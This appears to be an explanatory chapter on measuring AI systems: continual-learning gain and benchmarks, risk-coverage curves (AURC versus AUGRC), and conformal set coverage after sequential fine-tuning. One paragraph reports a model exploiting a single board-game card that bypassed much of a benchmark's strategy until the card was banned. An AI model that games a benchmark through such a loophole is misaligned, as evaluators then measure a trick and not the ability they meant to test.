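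The main objection to gain is that it depends on the headroom, the distance between the stateless reward and the maximum. GPT-5.4 could have gained at most 6.40 points, compared with 8.84 for Gemini. Asawa and colleagues therefore also calculate a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) / (maximum average reward − average reward without)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved. Physics teachers have used the same formula to compare courses. With this measure, Gemini's apparent lead over GPT-5.4 disappears, and Opus ranks first instead.

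Dividing by the headroom partly corrects for the ceiling, but it treats every part of the headroom as equally hard to capture. In sales, the first few points might require only remembering last year's figures, while the last few require an excellent model of demand. The formula also magnifies losses near the ceiling, so an agent that scores 0.95 without memory and 0.85 with it has a normalised gain of −200%.

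The result also depends on what counts as the maximum. In the database sequence, an agent scores the maximum of 1 only if it answers every question correctly without making any queries, which is hardly possible for an agent that has never seen the data. If every answer needs at least one query, the best achievable average is 0.93, and the published percentages understate how much of the possible learning took place.

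A more serious problem is that the stateless score is unreliable. Asawa and colleagues ran every system except Codex five times with memory, but ran each only once without it. Their error margins for gain are the same as those for reward, so the margins leave out any noise in the stateless run. For a given reward with memory, a lower stateless score always raises both gain and normalised gain.

In the cohort studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve systems, at 0.80, but the lowest reward, at −0.78. It ranks first for learning because it started so far behind. Its stateless total was −1.58, while the same model in the full-history system scored 0.58 without memory. The notepad system still ranks first after normalisation, at about 16%.

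### One number for six sequences

To rank systems, Asawa and colleagues average the six normalised gains, giving each sequence equal weight. They also average a normalised reward, which replaces each system's own stateless score with that of GPT-5.4 in the full-history system, so that all systems have the same reference point.

Weighting the tasks equally keeps the 120 poker hands from dominating the average, but it gives each of the 12 sales forecasts ten times the influence of a hand. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average normalised gain in the paper, 25.4%. Its gains, recalculated from the published totals, were 71% in sales, 25% in the database sequence, 24% in spectrum monitoring, 23% in the codebase, 7% in the cohort studies and 3% in poker. Sales accounts for almost half of the sum of these gains but only 4% of the problems.

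An average can also hide tasks on which memory made the results worse. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had an average gain of 18.2%, which includes a 75% gain in sales and a 25% loss in poker. In poker, it won 317 big blinds over the 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with its notes. Somebody choosing a memory system for a single job would do better to look at the sequence most like that job.

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page sorts systems by average reward. On 25 November 2026, seven of its twelve entries were:

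| System | Reward | Gain | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, full history | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Opus 4.7, full history | 18.3% | 19.5% | $50 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 9.2% | 15.5% | $8 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Small differences in rank mean little, because the 95% confidence intervals of the top three overlapped in the June paper and some averages have changed since then. For example, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a reward of 3.5% in the paper and 13.2% on the leaderboard. All the models on the leaderboard date from April 2026 or earlier, so it can't show whether newer ones learn better. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) covers eleven frontier model variants in 17 configurations. It also keeps the weights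 frozen, but still describes continual learning as a key challenge for the software around the models.

Asawa and colleagues publish a ranking but put more emphasis on trade-offs. They plot reward and gain against cost, and in each plot they draw a line through the systems that no other system beats on both measures. Most systems on the gain line have the full history, with Claude Code as the clear exception. ACE cost about eight times as much as Gemini 3 Flash with its full history and gained about half as much. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) likewise presents model strength, learning ability and cost as three things to balance.

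The paper also plots reward problem by problem. According to a talk published by Snorkel AI, this is because a single number can summarise independent problems, but learning should look like a curve that rises with experience.

### When remembered facts become wrong

The 40 database questions concern Amazon products in three categories. Asawa and colleagues abbreviated the column names and stored electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars, and the agent has to discover these details by running queries. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15-query budget the agent used. An agent that remembers which table and column identify verified purchases can count those purchases with one query and score 0.93, while an agent that has to find the table and column first might need three queries and score 0.80.

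After question 20, the database is migrated. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old price column stays. The dates of musical-instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old timestamps disappear. A new official table replaces the table of instrument attributes, which stays in the database as an incomplete legacy copy.

The change involving the old price column is the worst of these because a remembered query still runs and returns a plausible number. This is real drift, like the move of refund disputes from billing to returns.

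Under this scoring, one extra query to check a remembered fact lowers the reward by 0.07, while a wrong answer loses all of it. For an agent that could otherwise answer with one query, a check that reliably catches outdated facts raises the expected reward if the chance that the fact is outdated exceeds about 7%.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best, with a reward of 22.1 out of 40 and a gain of 13.9. Mem0 gained 12.9 and ACE only 2.4, both with GPT-5.4. These totals cover all 40 questions, so a system could gain a lot before the migration and lose some of it afterwards. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often keep early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers are wrong.

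Agents can also revise their forecasts too readily, letting the latest result outweigh all earlier ones. In the sales sequence, one agent lowered its estimate of demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next feedback, it forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

To separate these faults, Asawa and colleagues split normalised gain into two parts. Stability is the part earned on the first problem after each change in conditions, when the agent has only experience from before the change. Plasticity is the part earned on all other problems. Their sizes are hard to compare because stability covers fewer problems. In poker, the opponent changes four times, so only five of the 120 hands count towards stability, the four that follow a change and the very first, when the agent has no experience. In the cohort studies, five of the 20 problems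 count.

This stability measure tests whether old experience helps under new conditions, so it also differs from backward transfer (BWT), which re-tests the old tasks. Poker comes closer to a re-test because two earlier opponents return later in the sequence, but only the first hand after each return counts towards stability.

How much an agent can carry forward depends on how the problems are related. A gain of zero is a memory failure if later problems reuse earlier solutions, but not if the problems have nothing in common. For this reason, Shu and colleagues' 2026 benchmark AgentCL controls the stream of tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes the streams as covering coding, deep research and language reasoning, and as testing both memory and the ability to combine what the agent learned in different tasks.

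### Practising the same game

Another way to deal with varying difficulty is to repeat the same problem. EBR-bench, created by the research institute Epoch AI, has agents play *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. A playthrough covers the first five days of the campaign, offers 21 objectives and takes an experienced human two to four hours. Agents can keep notes between attempts and are told that only the last playthroughs count.

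The first results, published in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert human achieves. They also tried few of the 32 main types of deck, although the choice of cards can double the maximum score.

A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which means bad notes were not the whole explanation. But a more detailed guide later had a larger effect, so the advice in the first guide may have been part of the problem.

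Later in July, Epoch AI introduced a learning score that resembles gain. It compares two agents running on the same model. One plays ten times, and only the better result from its last two playthroughs counts. The other plays just twice and has to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the difference between the first agent's counted result and the second agent's better result. The score excludes anything an agent learns from its first playthrough to its second, because both agents can take notes.

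The July report's headline soon went out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero at the end of July, but by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three.

These gains are still small enough that a technical setting can change scores by a similar amount. When an agent's context gets too long, software compacts it into a summary. In August, Epoch AI found that compacting earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. GPT-5.5's increase equals about 2.8 objectives, as much as most frontier models gained from eight extra playthroughs.

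GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem when its scores jumped because it had learned to exploit one card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. Epoch AI considered this legitimate, and the best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted the benchmark to measure more than the discovery of a single trick. Several other leading models did about as well without the card. The meaning of a learning score therefore depends partly on which discoveries the evaluators want to count.

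### Notes or new weights

Continual Learning Bench has so far tested only systems that learn through their context or memory. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, some of which change the weights, on one small model, Qwen3-8B. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE edits a playbook. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and SDFT also pulls the model towards its previous version. GRPO and SDPO use reinforcement learning, training the model on scores for its own attempts. Cartridges and In-place TTT compress new material into small components or temporary weight changes.

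The study uses an accuracy matrix with an added row for the model before any update. It measures forward transfer against this row instead of an untrained network's scores, which accounts for the model's high initial skill much as the stateless run does.

In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each task. GEPA improved the model's financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the starting score on all three tasks. But each task required a different answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Some of GEPA's forgetting may therefore be incorrect formatting, which an extra line of instructions could fix, rather than lost knowledge of finance.

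The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with 50 questions about facts that stayed the same. As in the database migration, the model has to replace some beliefs and leave the others alone. In the main results, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

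A cleaner version of this test largely removes the damage. In the original, many of the "changed facts" were only formatting edits or reordered lists, and nearly correct answers received no credit. After the researchers filtered out such edits and gave partial credit, SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor lowered performance on the unchanged ones. SDPO's score on the last set of changed facts rose from 0.17 to about 0.22, and GRPO also reached about 0.22. The paper's summary says that distillation methods, which it takes to include SDPO, struggle to update outdated facts. The cleaner test supports this for SDFT but not for SDPO.

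In the third test, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from near 50% to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end only one future year was left to test on. Random guessing on 50 reports will score between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time, so the 62% is weak evidence that SDFT learned anything durable.

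The fourth test, which is closest to the work of an agent, consists of chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Only two methods were tested, each on a different model. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on successful examples from a stronger agent raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40.0%. The agents in Continual Learning Bench, by contrast, have to learn from their own mistakes.

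## Measuring selective prediction: the risk-coverage curve and a re-ranking of image classifiers

The invented company's ticket router had a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 3% at a confidence threshold of 0.9. Both figures depend on the threshold, so to compare models without fixing one, researchers mostly use the risk-coverage curve and the area under it (AURC).

### Building the curve

Evaluators run the model on labelled test cases and sort the cases by confidence, highest first. They accept the first case, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, calculating the selective risk each time. Each step lowers the confidence threshold slightly. The curve plots selective risk against coverage, and it stays near zero longest when the errors are at the end of the list.

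Suppose two systems each handle five cases. System A gets only its most confident case wrong. System B gets its second and third wrong.

| Cases accepted | Coverage | A: errors | A: selective risk | B: errors | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.250 | 2 | 0.500 |
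| 5 | 100% | 1 | 0.200 | 2 | 0.400 |

AURC is the mean of the selective risks, 0.457 for A and 0.413 for B. A lower AURC is better, so B ranks above A even though it makes twice as many errors.

The reason is that an early error counts again in every later row. With N cases, an error at rank t adds 1/t to the risk when t cases are accepted, 1/(t+1) at the next step, and so on down to 1/N. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

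weight(t) = (1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

For five cases, the weights are 0.457, 0.257, 0.157, 0.090 and 0.040. A's single error adds 0.457, and B's two errors add 0.257 + 0.157 = 0.413. An error on the most confident case weighs more than eleven times as much as one on the least confident.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives these weights for an unlimited supply of cases. Scaled to average 1, an error's weight is −ln(c), where c is the share of cases with at least as much confidence. An error at the edge of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6, one in the middle of the list 0.69, and one with 90% of cases above it 0.11. The weight grows without limit as c approaches zero.

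Even on a large test set, a single high-confidence error can raise the AURC substantially. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested an image classifier that made 470 errors on 10,000 images and had an AURC of 0.00438. One more error, on the image it was most confident about, would add 0.00098, an increase of more than a fifth.

### Thirteen confidence scores and two measures

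Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC is the wrong measure for comparing methods. They have no quarrel with selective risk at a single threshold, which is what a patient needs to know once a system has accepted her scan. Their objection is to averaging it over all thresholds, because the average mixes fractions with very different denominators. They set five requirements for a measure that covers every threshold:

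1. It depends both on the classifier's accuracy and on how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones.
2. If one of the two improves and the other stays the same, the measure improves.
3. It rates a ranking by the number of swaps needed to put all right answers first.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one from a separate model.
5. It works with any measure of error, not just right or wrong.

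They judge that AURC fails the second and third requirements. They measure ranking quality with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC alone fails the first requirement, because a model can rank its answers perfectly by confidence and still get most of them wrong.

A third system, C, shows how AURC breaks the second requirement. C errs on its first and fifth cases, so it has the same accuracy as B. Each system has six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. C orders three of them correctly and B only two, yet C's AURC is worse, at 0.497.

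Correcting a wrong answer or moving an error below a right answer still always lowers AURC, because all the weights are positive and shrink down the list. AURC and AUROC can disagree about two equally accurate systems only if one system's errors rank higher than the other's in some places and lower in others, as with B and C. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that, at equal accuracy, one system's risk-coverage curve is better throughout exactly when its ROC curve, whose area is AUROC, is better throughout.

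Traub and colleagues propose a replacement, AUGRC, which differs only in dividing the accepted errors at each step by all N cases instead of by the accepted ones. A has one accepted error out of five cases at every step, so its AUGRC is 0.20. B's values are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so its AUGRC is their mean, 0.28.

| System | Errors at ranks | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
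| A | 1 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.457 | 0.20 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.413 | 0.28 |
| C | 1 and 5 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.24 |

An error at rank t now has a weight of (N − t + 1)/N². With N = 5, the weights are 0.20, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. (The paper's appendix has −1 where this formula has +1.) The weights fall in equal steps, so an error at the top rank counts about twice as much as one in the middle, however many cases there are.

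AUGRC also has a plain meaning. If every level of coverage is equally likely, it is the expected share of all cases that the system accepts and gets wrong. Traub and colleagues call these silent failures. For right-or-wrong errors it follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking, and the first is the amount an imperfect ranking adds. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.005 if the ranking is perfect and 0.05 if it is random. AUGRC is also half the probability that, for two randomly drawn cases, the classifier gets both wrong, or gets only one wrong and is more confident in that one. Traub and colleagues leave out the "half" in their description.

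To test whether the choice of measure matters in practice, they used both measures to rank 13 confidence scores on an existing benchmark, FD-Shifts. Its six image collections include house numbers, small everyday photographs, wildlife camera images and tissue samples. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. Others use the entropy of the probabilities, or average many runs of a network with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Some need special training, such as DeepGamblers, which trains the network to reserve part of its "bet" on uncertain images.

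Based on average ranks over 500 resampled versions of the test set, the three best scores changed on five of the six collections. Significance tests suggested that both rankings were stable. On the original test sets, the top three changed on only three collections, and the best score stayed the same on all six. Part of the change also comes from tuning, since training settings were chosen separately for each measure on validation data. With the same settings for both measures, the top three changed on two collections.

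Scores lower in the ranking moved further. On BREEDS, a 13-class collection, two of the dropout scores fell five places, from fourth to ninth and from fifth to tenth. The choice between AURC and AUGRC therefore matters most to someone comparing a new method with its closest competitors, and less to someone looking for the best method.

The clearest case comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A DeepGamblers method had higher accuracy and better ranking than a dropout method. AUGRC placed DeepGamblers third and dropout seventh, but AURC placed them eighth and fifth. Four of the DeepGamblers network's 446 errors, all made at high confidence, produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. AURC can therefore heavily penalise a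 classifier for a correct prediction on a mislabelled image.

Neither measure shows which confidence score to use when the data change. Under AUGRC, a DeepGamblers score that ranked fourth on ordinary tissue images came last on a shifted version of them. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right, ranked fifth on the ordinary images and first on the shifted ones. For the simplest score, shifted data raised AUGRC by much more than the gap between that score and any competitor. Its AUGRC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.005 to 0.068 when the images were corrupted, and to between 0.15 and 0.29 when the test included classes absent from the training data.

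### Subtracting the best possible value

A classifier that makes many errors has a high AURC even if its confidence scores rank every error below every correct prediction. To judge the scores alone, researchers often subtract the AURC that the classifier would have with this perfect ranking. The difference is called the excess AURC.

With many cases and an error rate of e, the best possible AURC is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). The curve is zero until the right answers run out at a coverage of 1 − e, and this is the area under the rest. A confidence score that is pure noise leaves the risk at e for every coverage, so its AURC is e. Subtracting gives the excess AURC of a worthless score:

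excess AURC = −(1 − e) ln(1 − e)

This is 0.095 for a classifier with 10% errors and 0.306 for one with 40%. The two classifiers' confidence scores are equally uninformative, but the second looks about three times worse, so the subtraction has not removed the effect of accuracy.

Excess AURC varies with accuracy but does not reliably reward it, so two complaints that appear to contradict each other are both justified. Ding and colleagues complain that excess AURC leaves accuracy out, while Traub and colleagues, citing two papers from 2023, say that it is still sensitive to accuracy. Ding and colleagues changed 300 of their image classifier's least confident right answers to wrong ones. The altered classifier is worse or no better at every threshold, so its AURC rose from 0.00438 to 0.00605. By the formula above, however, its excess AURC fell from about 0.0033 to 0.0030.

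The excess of AUGRC over its best possible value has a simpler form, (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy). It still depends on accuracy, but an evaluator can divide out the known factor accuracy × (1 − accuracy) to recover the quality of the ranking.

Normalised AURC goes a step further than excess AURC and divides by the distance between a random and a perfect ranking:

normalised AURC = (AURC − best AURC) / (random AURC − best AURC)

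The normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the model's accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare confidence scores for a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. The model's first choice is right only 13% of the time, so the raw AURC would mostly reflect its errors. The best confidence score measures uncertainty about which candidate molecule is correct and has a normalised AURC of 0.347. Scores based on uncertainty about individual chemical features have values above 0.9, hardly better than random.

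The normalised version still uses the old rank weights. System C orders half of its pairs correctly, as a random ranking would on average, and its normalised AURC is 1.36. System B orders only a third of its pairs correctly but has a lower, and so better, score of 1.05. The rescaling sets only the two ends of the scale, so an error near the top of the ranking still raises the score far more than one in the middle.

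### Ties, endpoints and small samples

Two programs can calculate different AURCs from the same predictions, for example when some cases have tied confidence. Suppose B had given the same confidence to its second, third and fourth cases, two of which it got wrong. A program that leaves tied cases in their stored order could return an AURC from 0.247 to 0.413, depending on that order.

Ties are common when a language model states its confidence in round numbers, and a model that only answers or refuses has just two confidence levels. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles ties in its own measure by giving each tied case the average weight of the ranks the group occupies. For B, this method gives an AURC of 0.336. Evaluators can also accept tied cases only together, because no threshold can separate them, which gives 0.380. Either method is defensible if evaluators use it throughout.

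Scores can also differ because of how the left end of the curve is handled. Before the system accepts any case, selective risk is zero divided by zero. The plain mean avoids the problem by starting at the first case. A program that joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them needs a starting point. If it starts at the first accepted case, A scores 0.337 and B 0.373, so A is now ahead. AUGRC doesn't require this choice because its curve starts at zero. Straight lines lower its values slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18 for A and from 0.28 to 0.24 for B, and leave the order unchanged. The formula based on accuracy and AUROC also gives 0.18 and 0.24.

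A finite sample gives only an estimate of the AURC on future cases. Zhou and colleagues compare the usual rank weights with a second set, obtained by putting the expected position of each case into −ln(c). Both sets converge on the true AURC as the sample grows, but both are generally biased on finite samples. The second set always gives the lower estimate, and it gives A and B exactly the same value, 0.358. Depending on the estimator, A can therefore rank above B, below B or level with it.

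With 10,000 cases, changing to the second set of weights reduces the penalty for an error on the most confident case by only about 6%. But evaluators often split a test set into groups, which can be small. Suppose the company has 200 labelled messages about returns and the router gets six wrong. In random order, six errors would give an expected AURC of 0.03. An error on the most confident message adds 0.029 by itself, so one unlucky label can make a good ranking look about as bad as random order. Resampling the test set, as Traub and colleagues did, at least shows how much the result depends on a few cases.

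### Errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A deployed classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of its classes, like the question about a new thermostat. It should pass these on too, but researchers have mostly tested for them separately from misclassifications. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) combines the two tests in a measure called DS-AURC (DS stands for "double scoring").

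The system gives each input one score for familiarity and another for confidence in its answer, and accepts the input only if both pass their thresholds. Every unfamiliar input that it accepts counts as an error:

risk = (wrong answers on accepted familiar inputs + accepted unfamiliar inputs) / all accepted inputs

Coverage here means the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts. Many combinations of the two thresholds give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the one with the lowest risk.

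This can reverse a choice between classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the CutMix training method raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% and improved the detection of handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but it made the confidence scores worse at finding ordinary errors. Overall, standard training had the better (lower) DS-AURC. With the same pair of scores, it was 0.199 for standard training and 0.247 for CutMix when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, and 0.351 and 0.391 when they looked quite different.

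Li and colleagues also report that two scores consistently do better than one. Their proof shows that two scores cannot do worse, because they choose the lowest risk available at each coverage. Even using the same score twice lowered the figure slightly in their table, from 0.2026 to 0.2024. The size of the gain is more informative. Adding a familiarity score based on the nearest training examples lowered the figure to 0.197 for similar unfamiliar images, and from 0.368 to 0.335 for very different ones.

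These figures are also optimistic because DS-AURC chooses its thresholds using the test answers. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data with one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them on another. They measured success with F1, which balances the share of accepted inputs that are correct against the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and gets right. Using two scores together gave an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given 31.9, so the loss from choosing them on validation data was about five times the gain from adding the second score.

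DS-AURC also depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the evaluators include. Suppose a system accepts 100 familiar inputs and gets five of them wrong. It also accepts a tenth of all unfamiliar inputs, each of which counts as an error. If the test includes 100 unfamiliar inputs, the system's risk is 15 in 110, or 14%. If it includes 1,000, the risk is 105 in 200, or 53%. DS-AURC can therefore fairly compare systems on the same test set, but it is a poor guide to the risk at a company whose customers ask about an unknown product once a day.

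### Errors with different costs

The usual calculation counts every error as 1, even though sending a delivery question to the wrong team wastes a few minutes and a wrong drug dose can kill someone. Lei and colleagues show formally why AURC cannot reflect this difference. They write AURC as a sum over the ranked cases, in which each term is a rank weight multiplied by 1 for a wrong answer or 0 for a right one. The sum doesn't include the severity of errors, so two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC, however harmful those errors are. The same holds for AUGRC as long as it counts only right and wrong, because its curve is selective risk multiplied by coverage.

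Their alternative, UtilityAUC, assigns each response a value. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses an amount set for each question. Refusing a question that has no good answer also earns 1, while refusing an answerable one loses 2 by default. The evaluators keep the most confident responses, replace the others with refusals, and average the total value over all levels of coverage. A response's weight in this average falls in equal steps with its confidence rank, as in AUGRC.

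UtilityBench, the benchmark built for this measure, has 15,000 questions, half of them answerable. The costs come from language models that saw four questions at a time and picked those where a failure would do the most and the least harm. Twenty-five people made the same kind of judgement for 1,500 questions, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking. That is good agreement about which errors are worse, but the exact costs also depend on how Lei and colleagues calculated them from the rankings.

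Of the 20 language models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered the largest share of answerable questions, 75%, and had a UtilityAUC of 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered only 62% but had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.823. The difference in cost explains only part of Gemini's higher score. Half the benchmark consists of questions that models should refuse, and Gemini also refused more of these, 92% compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main results don't include AURC, so they don't show how often AURC and UtilityAUC would rank real systems differently.

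They also give little information about how well the models rank their answers by confidence, because the main test used only two scores, one for answering and one for refusing. On a sample of 3,000 questions, letting five models state their confidence raised UtilityAUC by 5.6 to 6.5 points, or by about 3 to 4 when the instructions already mentioned that refusing was allowed. The stated confidence therefore contained information that the decision to answer or refuse lacked.

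An evaluator who knows the costs can also keep AURC and weight each error by its cost. If B's second error costs 20 times as much as its first, the sum becomes 0.257 × 1 + 0.157 × 20 = 3.39 instead of 0.413. AURC usually ignores costs only because predictions are scored as 0 or 1, and the hard part of changing this is finding credible costs. How costs should determine which cases go to a reviewer is a separate problem, covered by measuring escalation.

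### Reasons to keep AURC

Ding and colleagues recommended AURC because the measures then in common use gave better scores to worse classifiers. In their experiment with 300 spoiled answers, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, yet AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the new errors were all at the bottom of the list, where they were easy to separate from the right answers. Only AURC got worse, as it should. They point out that a reader who sees both accuracy and AUROC still can't tell which system is better without a combined measure.

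They also point out that AURC, unlike AUROC, works with any loss, a measure of how bad an answer is. For a system that outlines organs in medical scans, the loss can be the mismatch between the predicted and true outlines. In the molecule study, an answer counts as wrong if the true molecule is missing from the first 1, 5 or 20 candidates. The number of candidates considered affects which confidence score is best. For the first candidate alone, total uncertainty about the candidates was best, with a normalised AURC of 0.347, against 0.473 for a score based on how much the candidates' ranks varied between five trained networks. For the first 20, the rank-based score was better, at 0.324 against 0.359.

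Like AURC, AUGRC covers every threshold, accepts any loss and passes the test with the spoiled answers, where its value rises from 0.0039 to 0.0043. Computing either metric takes about half a millisecond for 1,000 cases.

The only remaining argument for AURC is the weighting that Traub and colleagues object to. A laboratory that will act on only the most confident tenth of its molecule identifications has good reason to give errors there more weight than AUGRC does. But if it already knows it will accept a tenth, it can report the selective risk at 10% coverage instead. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for such fixed settings, and suggest a partial AUGRC when only a certain range of coverage matters.

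Four later papers acknowledge AUGRC without giving up AURC, and none disputes the rank weights. Zhou and colleagues describe AUGRC as a comprehensive measure of reliability, but they estimate AURC and use it directly as a training objective. Li and colleagues list both measures and extend AURC. Jürgens and colleagues report AURC and its normalised form. Lei and colleagues credit Traub and colleagues with partly addressing the problem of unequal costs, because AUGRC allows any error function, but note that Traub and colleagues' experiments stayed within selective classification.

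Reporting both areas takes almost no extra work, and when they disagree, an evaluator should examine the most confident errors, starting with their labels. The evaluator still needs to check the threshold in use, because both areas use confidence only to rank the cases. If retraining raises the router's confidence on every message without changing the order of the messages or the router's answers, AURC and AUGRC stay the same while the reviewers' queue shrinks.

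## Measuring confidence after updates: language models fine-tuned on one task after another

After retraining, the invented company's router could choose the same team for every message as before, with the same accuracy, but give many of its mistakes a confidence of 0.95. The old threshold of 0.9 would then be stale, meaning it was set for a model no longer in use, and the error rate among accepted messages may be well above the earlier 3%.

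### Sets that contain the right answer

Researchers often study stale thresholds with conformal prediction. This method turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible answers, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the correct answer for a promised share of cases. The share of cases in which it really does is the set coverage. (Coverage without "set" still means the share of cases that a model decides alone.)

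Suppose the company wants the correct team to be in the set for at least 80% of messages. It takes nine labelled messages held out from training and looks up the probability the router gave the correct team for each. From highest to lowest, these are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. With n examples and a promised share of 1 − α, the threshold is the value at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.30.

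Every team with a probability of at least 0.30 now goes into the set. If a message gets 0.55 for billing and 0.35 for returns, its set is {billing, returns}. If it gets 0.97 for deliveries, its set contains only deliveries.

The promise holds because the correct team's probability for a new message is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps above, between and below the nine old values, and eight of those gaps are at or above 0.30. This is true however bad the router is, but it requires exchangeability. The old and new messages must come from the same source, so that their order carries no information, and the same model must score them all.

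An update breaks the last condition. Suppose the retrained router gives the correct teams for the same nine messages probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.12 and 0.02. Its first choice is still right for seven messages, but only seven of the nine probabilities now reach 0.30, down from eight, because the router gives more probability to its first choices and less to its second choices. If the company escalates every message whose set contains more than one team, fewer messages will reach its reviewers.

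### Set coverage and accuracy in five language models

In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured both quantities as they fine-tuned language models on one task after another. They used five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters and trained a small set of added weights for each task. Each task had 10,000 examples for training, 1,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, and the promised set coverage was 90%.

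Seven of the eight task sequences involve choosing from a fixed list of answers. Two use standard tests of language understanding (GLUE and SuperGLUE), two move from general questions to law or medicine, one uses exam questions of increasing difficulty, one moves between news topics, and one mixes several of these. The eighth involves writing code, where prediction sets do not fit well, so the averages below exclude it.

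| Model | Loss of set coverage (points) | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 20.7 | 8.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3 1B | 17.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 4.4 |

The two largest models lost the least accuracy and the most set coverage. The most extreme case was Llama-3 8B on GLUE, where set coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy fell by three points. Methods for reducing forgetting helped much less with set coverage than with accuracy. On the mixed sequence, replaying 5% of the old training data reduced Llama-3 8B's accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but reduced its set coverage loss only from 33.1 points to 22.8.

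The only GLUE run published task by task is less convincing. It shows Pythia 1.4B, with thresholds from before any fine-tuning:

| Task, in training order | Accuracy before | Set coverage before | After task 1 | After task 3 | After task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
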